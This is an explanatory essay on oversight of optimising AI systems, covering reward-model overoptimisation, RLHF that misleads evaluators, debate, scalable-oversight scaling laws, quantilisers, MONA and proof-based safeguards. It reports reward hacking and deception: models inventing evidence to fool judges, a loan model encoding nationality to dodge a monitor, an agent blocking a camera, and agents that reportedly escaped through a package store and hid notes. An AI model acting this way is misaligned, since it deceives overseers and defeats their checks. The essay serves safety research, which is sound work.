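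Suppose that true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. One output in 1,000 then has an error above 10, while only about one in 10²³ has a true value above 10, so an approval score above 10 is almost certainly due to error. If the judge chooses from a million outputs, the winner's score will typically be around 100, nearly all of it error. The winner's true value will average about 0.04, compared with 4.9 for a perfect judge's choice. The same judge would help somewhat when choosing between two outputs, because huge errors would rarely come up.

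If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the gain keeps growing as selection gets stronger, provided true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove both results. They also consider a common safeguard in RLHF, which penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Developers measure this distance by KL divergence, which compares how likely the two versions are to produce each output. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may do little to prevent overrated outputs from raising the score. A model could produce a vastly overrated output once in 10,000 times and behave normally otherwise. If that output scored a million, the average score would rise by 100, but the model's overall behaviour would hardly change.

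Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for texts with extreme scores found none high enough to exploit in this way. This is fairly good news for those two models, but Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result requires errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that real errors are.

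A rating scale with a maximum prevents extreme errors, but it can still fail if convincing fakes outnumber excellent work. Suppose one output in 10,000 is excellent, one in 1,000 is a convincing fake, and the judge gives both ten out of ten. About ten of every eleven top-rated outputs will be fakes.

### Optimising against a model of the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by training a language model or by picking the highest-scoring of up to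 60,000 responses.

The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores went on rising. For best-of-n selection, the true gain followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is gone. Gao and colleagues had arrived at this formula from tests with up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000. The fall also means that the errors were not simply independent normal noise, which would have slowed the gain without reversing it.

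More encouragingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model sooner. But both models are tiny by 2026 standards, and two sizes are too few to extrapolate far from.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one after repeating the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true scores and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the gain grows roughly with

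√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. It also follows that K should grow no faster than log M, because optimising any harder gains nothing and may do harm. The rule fits their data well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. But the judge in both experiments was an AI, so neither could detect mistakes that people share.

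Fresh information about real results can slow the decline. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model to write programs that scored well with a fixed reward model, the programs' real performance fell by 90%. In another training run, they executed 10% of the programs and retrained the reward model on the results. Real performance ended up six times as high as in the first run. This works for programs because anyone can run them in seconds. It would help much less with a plan whose consequences take years to appear.

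### Human error rates before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a language model's work on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 15 minutes' reading, and the 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

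The evaluators judged the models' answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. RLHF barely improved the answers, but the evaluators approved them more often.

| Task | Change in approval | Human error rate | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
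| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence. In the programming task, they wrote less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tend to write.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. The software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

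They repaired the version with the general reward model and used a newer language model that could process the whole passage. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They also found shortened text in the programming task, but they did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was deliberately limited to make the design realistic.

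The criticism seems right about ordinary RLHF, since competent developers would not hide the passage from both models. The human results still support a narrower claim, that a system with no way to learn which answers were right learned to sound convincing, and people given three minutes could not tell the difference. The same could happen without any bug on questions where neither the developers nor the system can easily find out the right answer.

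The programming task also deliberately rewarded programs for passing only the two simplest tests. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe such cases with a general model borrowed from the economics of employment. An agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If the evaluation influences the agent at all, the agent puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the employer would want. They add that each pair of tools an agent can combine may create a new way to go wrong. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 100 tools make 4,950, so evaluators who add a fixed number of checks for each new tool fall further and further behind.

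The proof compares the agent's work with the best possible use of its effort. It does not show that the work is bad or gets worse with training. Evaluators may also need fewer checks than they do in the model, because one test of the finished product can reveal faults in how several tools worked together.

### Critics and debates

If judges fail because they overlook flaws, another AI could point the flaws out. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions in front of a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 and showed that, in theory, debate greatly extends what a weak judge can decide.

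In chess, for example, a judge may be unable to tell whether a move wins, but one debater can claim that it does, and the other can choose what it considers the best reply. They alternate moves until the game ends, and the judge follows this single line of play to see who won. If both debaters play perfectly, the result settles the original claim, even for a win that takes 549 moves.

But if the second debater misses the refutation, the judge accepts a false claim. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. Whether training produces a truthful debater depends on whether lies are harder to defend than to expose, which may vary by subject.

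Experiments with debate have given mixed results. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), early debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In later work, skilled human debaters helped the judge but GPT-4 debaters did not. Debate worked better when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver was rewarded with the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the vote, and the critic was rewarded with the share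 of unfavourable votes.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly constant for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up.

| What the solver was trained on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's approval, no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's approval after criticism | 74.7% |
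| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training on approval and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, with good reason. Developers who cannot measure the truth cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained without any such restriction will probably end up exploiting the judge. In a similar experiment by another group in 2026, the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems in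 that experiment were too easy for the models.

A weaker judge was fooled sooner, though letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. These results are useful, but a judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems is not much weaker than the system it supervises.

### Long arguments and wide gaps

A debater can also win with a flawed argument if nobody can find the flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and a careful reader thinks each is 99.9% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. The opposing debater can truthfully say that the argument probably contains an error, but any step it challenges will almost certainly be right.

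Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. A judge who rejected every such argument would also reject correct long arguments, while one who accepted them all would let a dishonest debater win by adding steps. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2025 some conditions under which a form of debate that breaks arguments into smaller parts remains reliable. These conditions limit the problem to some kinds of argument, but a judge still has to know which kind she is judging.

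The judge's disadvantage also grows with the difference in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. In chess, a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about 91% of the points. They had models of different strengths play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to stop or catch a stronger opponent, and fitted curves to the results. They then used the curves to study a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next.

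| Game | Estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which some players hide their allegiance | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A wargame | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate did much better than the other games, which suggests that the form of supervision matters as well as the gap. Still, at the rate for debate, an overseer would succeed three times in a row only about 14% of the time, assuming each attempt was independent.

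Games with a winner and a loser may make supervision look harder than it is, because a real overseer who is unsure can often refuse the output, test it or ask for something simpler. The figures also apply to an opponent that is trying to win, which not every AI is. But they suggest that success at today's modest capability gaps is weak evidence of success at larger ones.

### Checking a long computation with a few questions

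An interactive proof lets a weak checker question a powerful system that it doesn't trust, and accept a result only if the answers make fraud very unlikely. Cryptographers have built such proofs since the 1980s, but for purely mathematical computations. Chen and colleagues extended them to some computations that also depend on human judgement.

One of their examples is a long legal contract. An expert could judge every passage, but this would cost too much. Suppose the firm can write down a procedure that asks a question about each passage and combines the replies into a verdict. An AI carries out the procedure and predicts what the expert would say each time. In outline, the check then works as follows:

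1. The AI fixes its list of predicted replies, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The checker uses an interactive proof to confirm that the verdict really follows from those replies.
3. The checker picks a few replies at random and asks the expert the same questions.
4. It rejects the verdict if the expert disagrees.

The second step can be quick because the AI encodes its working so that an incorrect calculation shows up throughout the encoding, so the checker can detect it by reading only a few places.

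The third step works only if the procedure is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the replies never changes the verdict. To produce a false verdict, the AI would then have to falsify more than that share. If it had to falsify at least 10%, for example, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding a false reply, whether there were a thousand replies or a billion.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when people supply the replies. People make mistakes, so a verdict that depends on every reply would be of little use. A firm can also make a procedure more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority view, but this does not help if most of them are wrong for the same reason. The proof guarantees that the verdict is roughly what the procedure would have produced with the expert's own replies, even if those replies are wrong.

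Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made the method more efficient by saving and restoring the AI program. The checker saves the AI's state just after it has worked out its replies, asks about one of them, restores the saved state and asks about the next. The AI has no memory of the earlier questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them.

Tests of the method used computations with between 256 and about 67 million questions for a simple image classifier, which took the place of the human expert. The checker typically needed about 76 questions at every size and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. Checking became faster than running the whole computation at about 7 million questions, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size. These times exclude a preparatory step that the checker has to do once for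 each procedure.

The guarantee fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the checker does not restore. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated by leaving notes in a package store, so this is a practical concern.

Spot checks are also unreliable when the verdict depends on a single reply. If the dispatcher asks whether each of 4,000 roads is safe for vans, and only the ambulance lane is not, 76 random checks have about a 2% chance of including it. Spot-checking an argument with one flawed step among a thousand has the same weakness. Other researchers have proved that no interactive proof of this kind can be efficient for every computation, because when the result depends on every reply, the checker has to verify them all.

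Chen and colleagues start with the problem of training an AI on tasks that people understand poorly. But both of these methods require a complete description of the computation, so they do not solve the problem for tasks that nobody knows how to do. Someone can write down which questions an expert should ask when reviewing a contract and how to combine the answers, but nobody can write such a description for inventing a cancer drug, because nobody knows the steps.

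People can sometimes apply the method to evaluating a solution instead of finding one. Physicists had no recipe for inventing the gravitational-wave detectors that Krenn's program found, but they had one for calculating a detector's sensitivity, and a proof could confirm that an AI had followed it correctly. For a plan that affects the wider world, the recipe would have to calculate harm, so people would still face the problem of writing the specification.

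### Reviewers at work

Outside the laboratory, reviewers often lack the time to read what they approve. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise such systems. Users who are constantly asked for approval stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers save time by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct once it passes its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts are reasonable for someone in a hurry, but a system trained on approval could learn to exploit all of them.

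Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the job of stepping in when it fails, but takes away the practice that keeps them good at it. Mitchell and colleagues cite recent evidence of this skill loss among people who use AI. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and designing software that makes them stop and think at important moments. Their position paper reports no new measurements, so it does not show how much these steps would help.

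More time would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, where staff noticed the agents' message board in June and let the test continue.

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, that police forces face a similar problem with general-purpose AI. Experts can measure how often a face-matching program is wrong before officers rely on it, because it does only one job. A language model may both summarise witness statements and sort requests for help, and no single error rate covers both tasks. A summary can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. To rule this out, an officer has to read the original statement, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

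Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until better evidence exists. They are probably right that the evidence is thin, but that also makes it hard to know how bad human review is. Employers could find out by slipping outputs with known faults into normal work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The count would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

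## Limiting the options instead of inspecting the best one

Designers can restrict a search beforehand so that harmful options are rare or out of reach, instead of relying on a reviewer to judge whatever the search produces, however strange it is. Someone still has to decide what the restriction allows, but nobody has to survey the whole option space or recognise the harm in the winning option.

### Quantilisers

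The parcel firm could train a program to propose routes as its dispatchers would, with the same habits and occasional mistakes. Each morning the firm could generate 1,000 proposals and use one of the ten fastest, picked at random. The van would usually get a faster route than a dispatcher would plan. It would hardly ever take the ambulance lane, because dispatchers hardly ever plan a route through it.

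This program is a quantiliser, a design by Jessica Taylor. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, with the options ranked by expected U. In this example, q is 1%. The trusted distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. With q at 100%, a quantiliser imitates people. As q shrinks, it becomes more like an ordinary optimiser, but it still chooses only from actions people might take.

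Taylor proved that a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of sampling from the trusted distribution. D(a) is the probability of option a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) is its probability under the quantiliser, and h(a) ≥ 0 is the harm it does.

1. The quantiliser discards every option outside the top fraction. The remaining options had a total probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1.
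2. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
3. Expected harm is the sum of probability times harm over all options. Since no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, neither does the sum:

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

Suppose the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. With q at 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. With q at one in a million, the upper limit is 1, so there is no guarantee.

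The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the disastrous options are among the highest-scoring ones. In the earlier numerical example, the unsafe options' scores had twice the spread of the safe ones'. A random pick there is unsafe 0.1% of the time, so the bound for a q of 1% is 10%. The actual chance of an unsafe pick is about 1.2%, compared with more than 99% for an ordinary optimiser.

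### Choosing q

A smaller q gives a higher U but a weaker guarantee. In the simplest case, V is U minus some hidden harm. If the hidden harm averages k in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser's average V is at least its average U minus k/q. The table shows an invented example in which U is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k is 0.01.

| q | Average U | Guaranteed average V |
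|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | −6.63 |

A q of about 2.5% gives the best guarantee. But if the designers had underestimated k and it was really 0.1, the guarantee at that q would fall to −1.66, far worse than imitation.

The firm therefore has to know how much harm its dispatchers' routes do. Its records will show common harms, but rare disasters are much harder to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one route in a million ends in disaster, the firm would have to observe about three million routes without a disaster, which would take more than 8,000 years at one route a day.

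If people know only the average harm of the trusted distribution, no method gives a better guarantee than a quantiliser. All the harm might lie in a single option, so the only protection is to limit how much more likely any option can become. A quantiliser gets the highest U possible under that limit by putting as much probability as the limit allows on the best options.

*Explained simply quantilizers* compares this with the KL penalty in RLHF, but the penalty doesn't limit individual options in the same way. It might let the probability of a vastly overrated output rise from one in a trillion to one in 10,000, whereas a quantiliser with a q of 1% could raise it only to one in ten billion.

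### Where the guarantee fails

The bound requires hidden effects to be harmful or neutral. Suppose half of the dispatchers' routes have large unrecorded benefits, and the other half do equally large unrecorded harm. The average hidden effect is zero, but the fastest 1% might all come from the harmful half. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only pure imitation has a guarantee if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, and says this condition fairly describes a fully general, autonomous task. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or ordinary optimisation gives a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

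The method is also weaker when choices are repeated. If a system picks each of six steps from the top 10%, a particular sequence of six can become a million times as likely as it was before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. An agent that breaks into a computer in several steps, none of them harmful alone, would violate that assumption.

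The trusted distribution may also be hard to obtain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model, which learns to produce examples like those in its training data. A language model could supply plans that resemble human ones. But if someone prompts it for a plan better than almost any person could write, it may predict what a powerful AI would write, and nobody has reason to trust that distribution.

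In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed objective and recordings of human players, and reports that ordinary optimisers exploited the objective every time. In one task, the optimiser had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but the objective rewarded leaning forwards, so the robot leaned over and fell. The quantilisers did better than the optimisers on all three tasks.

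However, quantilisers did not do much better than imitation. A quantiliser with a q of 1% clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. One difficulty is that a program has to learn the top fraction from examples, and 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four.

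A quantiliser also gives up good options that people rarely choose. AlphaGo's move 37 was a 1-in-10,000 choice for a human. A quantiliser with human play as its trusted distribution and a q of 1% would have played it at most once in 100 times. The limit that keeps the van out of the ambulance lane also rules out most discoveries, because it applies to anything people seldom do, whether harmful or useful.

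### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. Usually, each action gets credit for later rewards as well as its immediate one. The system can therefore learn that an odd first step leads to a high reward ten steps later, even if no one understands why.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this credit for later rewards. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer predicts how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the prediction becomes part of the reward:

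- Ordinary training: credit for a step = its immediate reward + the rewards expected later.
- MONA: credit for a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

Under MONA, the overseer does not approve a step whose purpose they can't see, so training gives the system no incentive to learn it. The overseer therefore doesn't have to detect harm, whereas in ordinary inspection a harmful plan gets through if the reviewer notices nothing wrong.

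Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. Two used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third used a simple simulated grid.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed them but failed better tests | Scored lower on its own tests but higher on the better ones |
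| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the wording | Scored about as well as possible without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while their cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The system trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, but it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, that system's performance dropped sharply, but the change made no difference to the system trained with MONA.

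In the two language-model tasks, both methods used exactly the same rewards, so the difference in results came from how far back each method assigned credit for those rewards. This is good evidence that the mechanism works. However, these tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had designed them so that cheating would increase the reward. In a fourth task, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude in auctions. The bidders tried colluding but did not continue, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

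### What the overseer still has to judge

Approval must be a forecast of results, because the cheating returns if approval depends on the results themselves. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed the task after each summary, and the result determined the approval. The system learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the fixed model used it to decide.

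Getting forecasts from a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If traders in a prediction market bet on whether a summary will lead to a high reward, some may notice the hidden nationality and bet that it will. Their forecast would be right, and the overseer would reward the cheating without knowing it.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. For example, a program can contain the expected answers to the tests. A system can also gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is useful, much as the models in the RLHF experiments learned to persuade their evaluators. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for people to judge accurately, but they admit that nobody knows how small this would have to be for a very capable system. If one step contains an entire plan, the overseer again has to inspect a finished output.

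MONA also does not rule out a system carrying out a long harmful plan. It removes one incentive to learn such plans, but a system might have learned them elsewhere or come across the first step by chance.

In return, MONA gives up strategies that are good for reasons nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think learning move 37 with MONA would be difficult, if not impossible, because experts did not see its value in advance. They prove that MONA can still improve on an expert. If the approval accurately predicts how well the expert would do after each step, the trained system scores at least as well as the expert. If the overseer giving approval had perfect foresight, MONA would not have to give up any good strategies.

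The MONA paper, published in January 2025, did not recommend the method for current systems, arguing that developers could still detect and correct most cheating. The case for accepting some loss of performance looks stronger since the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI was slow to trace to its own agents.

### Approved lists and conservative boundaries

A list of forbidden options leaves everything else open, so banning the encrypting device would only have led Schmidhuber's agent to something similar. With a list of approved options, anything nobody thought of stays unavailable. Arbital describes this approach as drawing conservative boundaries around approved policies, instead of searching as widely as possible and excluding the bad parts.

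If there are too many options to list, a system can learn from examples which ones to allow. Suppose the parcel firm gives a program some streets that drivers have confirmed are suitable for vans and some that are not. An ordinary classifier, which sorts things into categories, draws its boundary wherever it best separates the two groups, so it may approve a street unlike any it has seen. A conservative classifier approves only streets that closely resemble those confirmed as suitable, so it would reject some suitable new streets.

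Whether it rejects the ambulance lane depends on what data the firm gives it about each street. The lane might stand out if the data include road markings and neighbouring buildings. If they include only width and speed limit, the lane may look like any other street. The firm has to choose data that would distinguish the lane from a street, but it can do so without having thought of the lane.

An approved list of actions also helps only if people can predict what the actions do together. A route is harmless if every road on it is suitable for vans and it breaks no rule about the whole trip, such as a limit on the driver's hours. Computer commands are much harder to approve this way, because a sequence can do damage even if each command is harmless alone, and twenty permitted commands make about ten trillion sequences of ten.

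The mechanism that enforces a list can also fail. OpenAI's internal package store was in effect a list of approved software, and OpenAI's agents escaped through the store.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages a data centre, where designers can define a safe range of actions and let the system choose freely within it. They doubt that this will work for general-purpose agents, because there are usually many ways to achieve something in the real world, and people do not know which are dangerous. For such an agent, a list of allowed actions short enough to check would probably exclude most of the work people want it to do.

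### Limited tasks and mild optimisation

Designers can also restrict what they ask for. Arbital suggests giving an advanced AI a task of limited scope, so that its designers have to specify only the part of V that the task affects. The parcel firm might ask for twenty deliveries by six o'clock instead of the best possible delivery service. Arbital claims only that this might reduce unforeseen maxima.

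A limited task can still lead to unlimited effort, as it did for Yudkowsky's robot with the cauldron. It therefore needs mild optimisation, in which the system stops well short of the maximum. For example, the robot could stop once it was 99% sure the cauldron was full.

Stopping early doesn't guarantee a good result. If the parcel firm's program accepts the first route it finds that finishes by six, that route may still use the ambulance lane. If harm is more common among the very fastest routes, this program will tend to pick a harmful route less often than one that always picks the fastest. But people still have to judge whether an ordinary, adequate plan is safe.

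MIRI discusses another objection, that a system told only to do well enough might build a second system that maximises, since this is an effective way to meet the goal. A quantiliser would avoid this if people rarely did it. But programmers in 2026 routinely hand work to AI agents, so a quantiliser that imitated them would often do the same.

Developers lose little by giving an AI one small job at a time if Christiano is right that many small contributions are enough. But if Yudkowsky is right that safety requires a pivotal act, the necessary task has very large effects however carefully developers limit its goal. Small jobs can also add up to a result nobody approved, so someone has to monitor their combined effects.

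### Requiring a proof of safety

A stricter proposal would let an AI act only if it can prove that its action meets a safety specification. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this idea. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

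The method needs a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate showing that the system meets the specification in the model. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing.

One type of certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. For a power grid, the number would be zero in the state that engineers want and positive in every other state, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until it reaches zero, under some technical conditions the grid returns to the desired state from any starting point. Such a function can be very hard to find when a neural network controls the grid, but it is much easier to check. An AI can therefore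 search for the function while a small trusted program checks it.

The proof covers every state in the model, including states nobody has imagined, so no survey is needed. Ammann cites some practical support from HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers. One of the test systems was a helicopter that can carry people. But the work needed to prove software correct has grown steeply with its size, and ARIA hopes that AI will reduce that work.

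### Modelling the physical world

Critics doubt that such proofs can cover much of the physical world, because a proof applies to a model, and the model may leave something out. Thompson's circuit, for example, did not behave as the digital model of its chip predicted. Similarly, in some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in a neighbouring row. A proof that a program is correct usually assumes that the memory works, so another program on the same machine could use this flaw to make the verified program fail.

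People are even harder to model. Engineers have good equations for the current in a power line, but nobody has equations for how a million readers will respond to a message. Yudkowsky's objection to inspection also applies here, because nobody can accurately model a world they only partly understand.

Ammann plans for some of these difficulties. She wants models that can represent uncertainty even where nobody can assign a probability. While a system runs, a monitor would compare observations with the model, and a backup controller could take over if something went wrong. This is a sensible defence for an electricity grid, provided the monitor detects a mismatch early enough and the backup is safe. It would do little for an agent that sends messages, because nobody can take back a message after people have read it.

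A model can also allow for uncertainty by assuming the worst, but this makes proofs harder to find. If a model of human behaviour allowed for every possible response to a message, almost no message could be proved safe. Designers would lose the safe systems that nobody can prove safe, as well as every use for which no adequate model exists.

### The British programme in 2026

ARIA originally hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme aims instead to make society more resilient. AI had also advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

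The programme runs until the end of 2027 and starts with cybersecurity, where the system to be proved safe is mostly software. The plan is to move on to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes one team that is already working on pharmaceutical supply chains. Success in these bounded applications would not show that the method works for an agent that can act anywhere.

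Ammann expects AI to do more and more of the proving, which leaves people to check the specifications and assumptions. People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and she wants those affected to have a say. Part of the programme develops software that helps with this checking by finding unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

Such software could search a model for behaviour that the specification allows but people would not want. At the parcel firm, it could list every type of road that the rules let a van use, and the dispatcher might notice one that should not be allowed. It would have more trouble finding something that the model leaves out, such as an ambulance lane that the map records as an ordinary road.
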